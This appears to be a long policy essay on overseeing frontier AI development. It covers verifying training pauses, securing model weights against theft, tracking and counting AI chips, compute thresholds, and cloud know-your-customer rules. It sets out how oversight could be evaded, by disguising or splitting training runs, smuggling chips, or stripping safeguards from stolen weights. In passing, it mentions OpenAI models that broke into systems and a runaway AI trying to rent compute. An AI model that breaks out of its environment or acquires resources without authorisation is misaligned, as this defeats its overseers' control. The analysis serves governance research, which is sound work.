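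It is harder to tell whether a pause sets a precedent. Anthropic disclosed its summer pause two weeks after OpenAI announced its own, but each had security failures to deal with and might have paused regardless of the other. Within hours of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but they did not announce a matching delay. Anthropic's 14-day rule could have more influence if it shows legislators that a waiting period is practical.

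### How outsiders could check

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the new one. The company's account has some support, since its October prospectus had already disclosed the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. An employee could also expose a sham. Neither safeguard lets outsiders verify what the chips were doing.

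To verify a pause, an auditor would need the lab's original training schedule and records of what the machines ran until training restarted. Electricity use would show whether the machines were busy, but probably not whether they were training a model or serving customers. Evaluators working inside the company could examine the records, and if the lab rents its compute, its cloud provider could confirm some of them.

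Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their example, a company first spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and 19% on serving customers. It then cuts the capabilities share to 19% and raises the customer share to 51%, with most of the rest going to safeguards and other research. The company keeps using its chips, so it keeps earning money from them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

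Such an audit would have exposed the substitution at OpenAI, because moving chips from Astra to another model leaves the share of chips used for capabilities research unchanged. It would also have to track chips that an owner rents out. If SpaceX paused Grok and auditors looked only at SpaceX's own training, they would correctly report that the training had stopped, even if Anthropic was using the same machines to train Claude.

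## Are model weights safer with a firm that owns every layer?

A developer can pause or withdraw a model only while it controls every copy of the weights. In June 2026 the US government could make Anthropic suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models because Anthropic still decided who could use them. If someone had stolen the weights, neither Anthropic nor the government could have switched off the thief's copy.

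Running a model is far cheaper than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 but estimates that running a large model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough compute and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are part of the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to be careful.

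### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of frontier labs. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and sorted attackers into five classes by their resources. Each of its five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes the protection a developer needs against one of those classes.

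| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of RAND's measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
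| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier; eight layers |

RAND offers these measures as a starting point for security teams, not as a formal standard. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. An early version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence and for enclosures that block radio signals,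 which suggests that much of the top level depends on the building.

### What an owner can add

An owner's first advantage is that it has to trust fewer outsiders to keep its hardware secure. In hardware attestation, a security chip can calculate a short fingerprint of the software a server loads at startup and sign it with a key built into the chip. Another machine checks the fingerprint before releasing the key that decrypts the weights, so a server running altered software cannot read them. Tenants can use attestation too, but they have to trust whoever designed the chip. Google avoids some of that dependence by designing its own TPUs, though it still relies on Broadcom and on the factories that make the chips.

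A firm that owns its data centers can also vet the guards and technicians, install cameras and decide who may approach a machine. A cloud customer usually has to trust what the provider says about these measures. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka thinks Anthropic is unlikely to have camera access or tamper-proof entry records for all the cloud machines that run Claude. He argues that even with these, Anthropic could hardly check whether the provider had told the truth about where the machines were.

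An integrated firm can also make one security team responsible for everything from the data centre door to the finished app. This helps because attackers look for the weakest point, and RAND warns that strong software defences do not make up for poor physical security or a bribed employee. The team can also investigate a break-in without waiting for another company to share its records.

These advantages depend on the firm securing its own systems well. RAND notes that organisations get a good deal of protection just by using a modern cloud provider, and that those with little to spend on security should not try to build their own tools. A young lab that moved its weights from Google's cloud into its own first data centre could easily make them less safe.

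### What ownership can cost

A large firm has more employees who might steal something, but the risk to the weights depends on how many of them can access the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut that number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Weights can also end up outside the data centre. *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, mentions that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops.

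The methods used to train a model are harder to contain than its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of them away. Owning the data centre does not help prevent such leaks, and a firm whose researchers work closely with its cloud and product teams may have more people who could leak the methods.

An integrated firm with a cloud business also lets millions of strangers run software in its data centres. It has to keep them away from its own models, and a flaw in the system that separates customers could be present at every site. Suppose each layer of defence has a 10% chance of failing against a particular attacker. If two layers are independent, the chance that both fail is only 1%. If one team built both around the same faulty component, that chance could be as high as 10%.

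Anthropic's use of several clouds creates a different risk, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If three hosts each keep a copy behind two independent layers of protection, the chance that at least one is stolen is about 3%, three times the risk with one host. Using several types of chip helps Anthropic keep Claude running when a supplier fails, but does not make the weights harder to steal. In this example, spreading the copies is still less dangerous than relying on one flawed design.

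An AI developer that rents computing from a cloud provider has good reason to complain if it discovers a weakness in the provider's security, and it may be able to move its weights elsewhere. Google runs its models in its own data centers, so its security staff can complain only to Google's management.

Large technology firms have suffered serious breaches despite owning their infrastructure. RAND cites an attack on Google, reported in 2010, that began with targeted phishing and compromised trade secrets, and a 2022 attack in which hackers stole source code from Microsoft.

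### Can a tenant keep weights from its landlord?

Habryka argues that a lab's weights can be no safer than its compute providers make them. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised strong protection against attackers including corporate espionage teams. But Claude runs in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Habryka reasons that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's specialists could get to the machines and probably extract the weights.

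Habryka considers it unlikely that Microsoft, Google or Amazon would steal model weights. He guesses that there is a 50% chance that at least one of them has a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak replied on Twitter that such a theft would be a felony and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka answered that Volkswagen had cheated on emissions tests despite similar risks. Google and Amazon have another reason not to try, since a theft could reduce the value of their stakes in Anthropic.

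Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in the cloud as everywhere else. Habryka concluded from this and other replies that Anthropic counts cloud companies' staff as "insiders" and excludes those with privileged access from its promise. He estimated that this would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when most readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100. One of Clinton's colleagues at Anthropic doubted that thousands of people at the company's partners had authorised access to the weights. The two sides were partly counting different things, because someone can have access to a machine without permission to read what is on it.

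Confidential computing could reduce how much a lab has to trust the company whose machines it rents. A lab can encrypt weights while they are stored or moving between machines, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to use them. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area (a trusted execution environment) that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. The lab uses attestation to check that this area is running the right software, and only then sends the decryption key.

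RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged it "not production-ready" in mid-2024. It also has limits that better engineering may not remove, because someone who can open the machine has far more ways to attack it than someone who can only send it commands. Habryka cites an Anthropic paper on what confidential computing would need, and believes most of those requirements were not yet standard practice in data centres. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that trusted execution environments are not enough for the most sensitive national security work, and proposes stronger protection built into the hardware.

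Confidential computing gives customers less protection from a cloud provider that also designs the chips, because customers have to trust the chip designer to vouch for the protected area. If Anthropic rents Nvidia chips from Microsoft, the provider and the chip designer are different firms, but if it rents TPUs from Google or Trainium chips from Amazon, one firm fills both roles.

In February 2026 Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). In April it chose two other security projects: a small-scale test of working under extreme security, and a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of weights. The check can reveal tampering with a model, but it does not stop anyone from copying the model.

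### What the developers promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could seriously help people carry out cyberattacks, build weapons of mass destruction or manipulate others on a large scale. This level is RAND's Security Level 2 (SL2) plus measures against insiders and well-funded criminals, such as background checks and a dedicated insider risk team. Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research and SL4 for one that can fully automate it.

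Google has discretion in how it applies these levels. It has adopted RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures. It may also accept weaker security if it judges this adequate, for example because rivals protect similar models no better. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new level but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

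Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain at least the company's existing protections, known as ASL-3. It recommends roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate research, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level alone. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but says it cannot guarantee how well its defences will work against future attackers.

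OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. It has since begun renting computing capacity from Oracle and CoreWeave, so more cloud providers may now hold copies. In 2026, OpenAI took measures such as moving work on Astra to more secure environments, mainly in response to break-ins by its own models. A human thief could also have used the flaws those models found.

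| Developer | Who runs the machines | Stated protection | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Mostly Google | SL2+ for dangerous misuse; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | A review of the written framework |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and smaller providers | ASL-3; SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry | Habryka's challenge, based on public information |
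| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | More secure environments for its most capable models | None specific to its weights |

Neither outside assessment involved testing the defences the firms say they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is weak evidence of good security, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said most advanced state attacks never become public.

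### Ownership or effort?

Up to about SL3, security effort seems to matter more than ownership. A firm that rents its machines can restrict access, monitor its staff and hire outsiders to test its defences, just as an owner can. Google, which owns most of its machines, and Anthropic, which rents them, also promise roughly similar protection. Google's reasons for stopping at 2+ for models that could aid cyberattacks have little to do with hardware. It acknowledges that powerful states might want such models, but thinks society could adapt to a theft and that stricter security would hold back innovation too much.

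The known leaks support this view. RAND refers to models from Meta and the French company Mistral that leaked online after the developers had given copies to people outside the company. Meta's ownership of its data centres could not prevent that. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that in March 2026 an unsecured cache exposed nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files to the public, though not the company's model weights. More careful configuration would have prevented this, whoever owned the servers.

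Ownership becomes more important at SL4 and SL5, where the defences include the building and the chips. In October 2026 Anthropic added goals for data-centre security, explaining that these matter more as its own sites expand. It had also built a prototype of an isolated working environment, but had not focused on the matching physical controls. A lab can install such controls without owning the data centre if its lease gives it sole use of the building and a say over who enters. Anthropic's planned dedicated sites could give it both, while leaving a partner's staff in charge of the machines.

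## Do a few large chip owners make compute easier to oversee?

Many proposals for overseeing AI start with chips because they can't be copied, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights without anyone noticing. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips can be detected, withheld and counted, and their supply chain is concentrated.

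Chips are detectable because a frontier model needs so many. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, without counting networking, storage and cooling. Its owner needs permits, a large grid connection and a building that can cover several football fields. An owner could try to hide the machines underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had yet shown that this works for an AI supercomputer.

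Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published algorithm can't be controlled this way. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, a method of encryption. Chips are also quantifiable because an inspector can count them and multiply by their known speed to get their total computing power.

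The AI supply chain is concentrated because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML sells. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

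### What a short list of owners offers

Five companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, so a government could register most of it by dealing with only those five. Belfield thinks international rules for frontier AI could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies. Inspectors who learn how one company keeps its records could use that knowledge at dozens of sites. They could also start from the company's own inventory, which it needs anyway for maintenance and accounting.

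The other 29% is harder to cover. Epoch AI, the source of these estimates, has no comprehensive breakdown of its owners beyond a few groups, such as Chinese companies. That share comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, more than Google has.

Concentrated ownership makes chips easier to count but not easier to withhold from developers. If Google owns the machines that train Gemini, only Google employees can disconnect Gemini's developers from them. A government could order Google to stop the training, if it had the legal power. It could also block deliveries of new chips, but Google would still have the millions it already owns.

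### Custom chips and missing sales records

Estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips are based largely on sales figures. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data centre revenue. Analysts estimate each customer's share of that half, and Epoch AI checks their estimates against each company's capital spending. The check works fairly well for Microsoft and Meta, which buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia.

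Estimating how many chips a company has from its capital spending works less well for Google. Google spent about $90 billion on capital projects in 2025, but that covers Nvidia chips, TPUs and the buildings for both, and Google doesn't say how much went on each. Google designs the TPU itself, so it never buys finished TPUs on the open market, where other customers' orders would give a clue to the price.

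The TPU still leaves one commercial trace, in the accounts of Broadcom, Google's partner on the chip. Epoch uses Broadcom's disclosures to estimate that Google spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips in 2025. Such estimates will get harder once Broadcom also sells TPUs to Anthropic, because its revenue will no longer show how many went to Google. If Google ever took over Broadcom's role, the main outside record would be at the factory that makes the chips.

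Ordinary sales records have gaps too. Companies rarely disclose what they buy from Nvidia, and many of its chips pass through server manufacturers or distributors on the way to their final owner. Integration therefore removes part of a public record that was already incomplete. It matters less to a regulator who can demand documents, because a custom chip depends on many of the same suppliers as any other:

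- **Fabrication.** TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed for each design. Sastry and colleagues suggest that monitors could catch a factory that under-reports its output by putting instruments on its equipment or looking for undeclared purchases of materials.
- **Memory.** Accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Their deliveries would give a second estimate of how many chips a company could have assembled.
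- **Power and buildings.** Utilities know who has asked for a large connection, and satellites can photograph construction. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre.

These methods can establish roughly how many chips exist and where many of them are, but they provide much weaker evidence of what the chips are being used for.

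### A training run inside a large fleet

To secretly train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, a developer would need about 145,000 H100 chips. This assumes that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its advertised speed for 16-bit calculations, which comes to about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations per chip over the 100 days.

That is 2.9% of the 5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI attributes to Google. The table gives the same calculation for two smaller runs, which match the legal thresholds in the European Union and California. The power column uses Sastry and colleagues' figure of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, which excludes networking and cooling.

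| Size of run, in operations | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the servers | Share of Google's fleet | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding a chip in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (EU threshold) | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 0.06% | 5,200 |
| 10²⁶ (California threshold) | 29,000 | 37 megawatts | 0.6% | 520 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 184 megawatts | 2.9% | 100 |

Google's total would be the same whether those 145,000 chips were training a secret model, answering searches or standing idle. The total is also too uncertain to show a difference of that size, since Epoch's range for Google's TPUs alone is 1.4 million H100-equivalents wide, nearly ten times the size of the run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers uses, but a developer's total would not reveal an individual run either.

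Ownership figures are more useful for ruling out a training run than for confirming one. A company with 50,000 H100s would need about 290 days for the same run, even if it used every chip for it. An inspector could therefore be fairly confident that the company had not finished such a run in the past six months. An inspector could learn almost nothing about Google from the same kind of evidence, so chip counts are most useful for checking smaller owners, which matter least for oversight.

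Workload records could provide the missing information. For each job, they would list the chips used, when they started and stopped, and how heavily they were used. An inspector could multiply the chips' combined peak speed by their running time and utilization to estimate the number of operations, then add up the jobs that belonged to the same model. Network traffic would help to show which jobs were training. Chips that serve customers constantly exchange data with the internet, while those in a training cluster typically read data stored on site and communicate heavily with one another.

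*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a form of verification that doesn't require access to a company's code. Sensors outside the chips would measure power, chip activity and the flow of data between servers. The operator could also divide its chips into "pods" of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones outside. The pods could still answer customers' requests but would be badly suited to a large training run. The paper describes this as one of the most effective options if governments need verification soon, although limiting the connections has several drawbacks.

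Automatic classifiers can already recognise training when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator that disguises its work, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. This is a serious weakness at an integrated firm, where the company under inspection also produces the records. Sastry and colleagues propose chips that would cryptographically sign their own logs, so that a developer could prove what it had run without revealing the details, but much of that technology is still immature.

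Random checks would make a false record riskier. If an inspector picked 100 of Google's chips at random, there would be a 95% chance that at least one belonged to the 145,000-chip run. For the same chance of finding a chip from a run at the EU threshold, the inspector would need to check about 5,200 chips, or about one in a thousand. The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of chips and can match each one to a declared job.

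Belfield describes a simpler test, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips and treats a late answer as a sign that the chip may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the work, which protects trade secrets. But most of Google's chips are presumably busy with legitimate work, so a late answer would prove little without a workload record to compare it with.

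### Compute thresholds

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which training runs deserve attention. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities and poses a systemic risk, though the developer can contest this (Gomes 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Counting operations is useful because a company can estimate the number before training begins, whereas it may learn what a model can do only after training or even after release.

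More efficient algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in about three and a half years. The most capable models would probably still need enormous amounts of compute, so a threshold that rose over time could still cover them, but it would gradually stop covering models as dangerous as today's.

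Some risky changes to a model need very little compute. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Compute oversight can also miss specialised models, since a narrow system trained on good data can perform very well at one task with far less compute than a general-purpose model.

Reinforcement learning is hard to measure even when the law counts it. The model makes many attempts at tasks, and generating them is much the same work as answering customers. The attempts can run on many separate groups of chips, so the network traffic may not look like a single training run. This work could be especially hard to distinguish from normal service at a company that already answers billions of requests.

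A training compute threshold also doesn't count compute used after training. Sastry and colleagues note that a developer can get better results from a language model by running many copies in parallel and choosing the best answer. Two companies with the same model, and so the same training total, could therefore have very different capabilities if one owned 5 million chips and the other rented 50,000.

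Developers may also learn to spread training over several sites, each too small to attract notice. Having few owners does help here, because if one company owns all the sites, its central records can show that they worked on the same model, whereas a lab that splits its work among several cloud providers leaves each with only part of the evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines large-scale development as the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, and it counts chips in many places as one cluster. A 100-day run at the EU threshold would just about meet this definition.

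### Registering and locating chips

Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer of an advanced AI chip. Every chip would carry a physical identifier, and auditors could check the registry against the chips they found in data centres. A registry that recorded only sales to final customers would miss much of what happens to TPUs. The proposal also involves the factories and the firms that assemble and test chips, so the registry could record a TPU before Google received it.

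Governments have made more progress on checking where chips are, mainly because the United States wants to stop smuggling to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that in early December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or inventory of exported advanced chips.

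One way to check a chip's location is to have a server in a known place send it a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. A smuggler could delay the reply but could not make it arrive sooner than physics allows.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours using a central system of pings to locate chips and following up suspicious results with physical inspections. It finds the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and warns that the method has significant shortcomings. Pings can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is often precise enough to identify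 the country but not the building.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America (2026), *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*), but he has nothing in writing. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI chips to use its free tracking software (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), which casts doubt on the claim that tracking is infeasible.

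Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, points out a weakness in the March version of the act in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move chips before inspectors arrive.

The act would do little to reveal a hidden run at Google. It applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not cover TPUs that stay in American data centres. Even a perfect location check would only confirm that those chips were where Google said they were.

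Integration also raises the question of who should run such a system. When Nvidia tracks chips it has sold to a cloud company, the two firms at least have separate interests. If Google tracked its own TPUs, it would be checking itself. CSET recommends that a government-certified third party operate the servers, which would solve much of this problem. The same problem affects a more drastic idea discussed by Sastry and colleagues, a chip that stops working unless a regulator renews its digital licence. They suggest the chip's producer could administer the licences, but for TPUs that might mean Google.

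### An international agency and its critics

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would harmonise national rules and monitor whether countries complied. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified that country's regulatory system. Within each country, a developer that refused oversight could lose permission to accumulate large numbers of chips.

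A ban on chip sales would affect Google less than most companies because it designs its own accelerators. But Google couldn't make them without TSMC, so governments could still enforce the ban at the factory. Belfield acknowledges that building these institutions could take years or decades.

Gomes also wants an international body with a role like the nuclear agency's, but warns that restricting access can lead people to hide AI work. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips before the US Department of Justice broke it up in 2025. Even at $50,000 each, that would be 3,200 chips, enough for a single buyer to complete a training run at the EU threshold in about 90 days. Registering the five largest owners would not expose such a buyer, but a registry that tracked every chip from the factory might show that some were missing.

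Privacy is a further objection, particularly to workload records. Google's data centres also run customers' software, and records of that use could reveal private information or trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues warn that careless monitoring could be disastrous for privacy and human rights. The regulator's database would also be an attractive target for spies. If a handful of companies owned most of the chips, a single leak could reveal how nearly all the leading developers used their compute.

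Compliance would cost small owners more per machine than large ones. A large owner already tracks its machines in detail and can spread the expense over millions of them, while a small one might have to build a similar system for a few thousand. Belfield expects compliance to cost little compared with a frontier training run, which is reasonable for companies that can afford such a run. But as ordinary companies use more compute, a fixed threshold would cover more of them. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing and regularly reviewing which chips the rules cover.

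They also warn that powerful companies may try to use government control of compute for their own ends. An established owner could lobby for reporting rules that it can easily afford to follow but a newcomer cannot. Regulators might not resist hard, because five familiar companies are easier to supervise than fifty. If training frontier models required a licence to accumulate chips, a new lab would need permission to compete, while Google would already have millions of chips.

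## What check is lost when a lab stops renting from an outside cloud?

Amazon knows how many of its chips Anthropic uses, and it could switch them off. No outside company has that knowledge or power over most of the machines Google's model developers use. Some researchers want governments to make cloud companies monitor the labs that rent from them, much as banks have to monitor their customers for signs of money laundering. Under such a rule, a lab that moved to its own data centres would escape supervision unless the law treated it as its own cloud company.

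### Four roles for a cloud company

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers should act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. A securer protects a lab's models and data from theft. A record keeper logs who used which machines and for how long, so that investigators can trace a dangerous model to its developer after an accident. A verifier checks that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they declared. An enforcer limits or cuts off a customer that breaks the rules.

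Providers can do much of this with information they already collect for billing and maintenance. They do not normally read customers' code or data, which limits what they can do in each role.

| Role | What a provider can already see or do | What it would need the customer's code or data for |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guard the building, update the hardware, keep customers' work separate | Finding weaknesses in the lab's own software |
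| Record keeper | Store names, payments, hours of chip use and network traffic | Recording which model the chips trained, and on what data |
| Verifier | Check identities, recognise large training runs, estimate the number of operations | Confirming that a lab ran a safety test or left out forbidden data |
| Enforcer | Slow down, limit or close an account | Shutting off one dangerous model while the customer's other work continues |

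The estimate of operations is the most reliable of these checks, because a customer can hardly falsify the provider's own bill. But a lab may have used the rented chips to train several smaller models, so the bill gives only an upper limit on the operations used for any one of them.

To find out whether the chips were training a model, a provider has to look at data on how they behave. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect such data already, to make their services run better. In one set of experiments, software distinguished between ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using records from more than 3,000 jobs. But the researchers had run most of these jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so a commercial data centre would be a harder test.

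Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs and ten of them were undeclared training runs, software that was right 95% of the time would catch nine or ten. It would also flag about 50 legitimate jobs, so more than four in five of its warnings would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that customers declare what they are doing and that the provider investigate when its measurements don't match the declaration. A customer could still disguise a training run, though doing so would probably slow it down.

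Confidential computing can help a lab hide its model weights from a cloud provider. It might also let the lab prove to the provider, without revealing the model, that it ran a particular safety test. When Heim and colleagues wrote, developers had not yet shown that this works in ordinary commercial use.

### Know-your-customer rules for compute

Banks use know-your-customer rules to establish who really controls an account. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes adapting these rules to the cloud. The scheme would apply only to customers whose total computation passed a threshold, which the government would revise as training became more efficient. Providers would identify these customers, look for fraud, keep records, and report anyone who matched a profile that the government considered high-risk. A unit in the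 US Commerce Department would run the scheme.

Egan and Heim prefer this to relying only on chip export bans. An exporter cannot take back a chip or control its later use, but a cloud company can end a customer's access at any time. They add that if a runaway AI system tried to rent more computing power for itself, a provider that insisted on dealing with a real person or company could refuse it.

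A lab could avoid the threshold by dividing its work among several providers. To catch this, each provider would have to report both how much compute a customer used and how fast, and providers would have to share customer information with each other. Such sharing between competitors may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government to explain what it would allow.

They say only that it "could be desirable" for large technology companies that own their machines to monitor their internal use in the same way, and they leave the question to further research. Heim and colleagues say more firmly that a company should not escape the rules by calling its use internal.

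### The American cloud rule

The US government tried to require some of this in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Under the proposal, American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make foreign resellers do the same. The rule was based on two presidential orders, one from January 2021 about foreign hackers who used American clouds and one from October 2023 about AI. The Bureau noted that providers usually asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment but had no common standard beyond that.

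The proposal would also have made providers report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Fist's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?*, the report would have been due within 15 days and had to include the amount of compute, the expected start and end dates, and how the customer protected the weights. The government could also have ordered providers to restrict a foreign customer or a whole country that it linked to malicious hacking. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply, long enough for a 100-day training run to finish.

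These powers covered only foreigners. A French lab that trained a model on Microsoft's cloud might have appeared in a report, but OpenAI would not have, even if it trained a more dangerous model in the same building. American labs had to report their own large training runs under the 2023 order, but Heim and colleagues point out that it gave the government no way to check their reports.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the proposal's basis for the training reports. The 2021 order, which covers identity checks, is still available as a basis, and a notice on GovInfo, the government's document site, extended the national emergency behind it in March 2026. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still described the rule as proposed in a copy from March 2025, and the rule does not appear to have become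 final since.

In November 2026 the Bureau introduced know-your-customer duties through export controls instead. Companies now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s.

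Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from the listed countries. If the operator will not or cannot answer adequately, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign. The rule also covers customers from permitted countries who use the machines to train a model for a company from a listed country.

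The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise companies that renting out computing power was not an export. The Bureau had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. Even if the rule survives, it concerns chips sent abroad and does not require Amazon to report what Anthropic trains in an American data centre.

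### Privacy and the US Constitution

American courts might reject a stricter version of these duties. Lu (2025) examines two objections in *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology.

The first comes from the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable government searches. It does not normally restrict private companies, but a court may treat a cloud company as the government's agent if it searches customers' files only because the government wants it to. Courts also give less protection to information that people voluntarily give a business. Lu thinks the government can therefore probably collect figures on compute use, but not the contents of files that a customer has encrypted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer encryption that customers can set up so that the provider cannot read their data.

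The second objection is that the First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to speak. Some American courts have treated computer code as speech. Lu argues that an order to write software that unlocks customers' data would therefore probably be unconstitutional. A requirement to give an opinion about a model, such as whether it could help hackers, could also be challenged.

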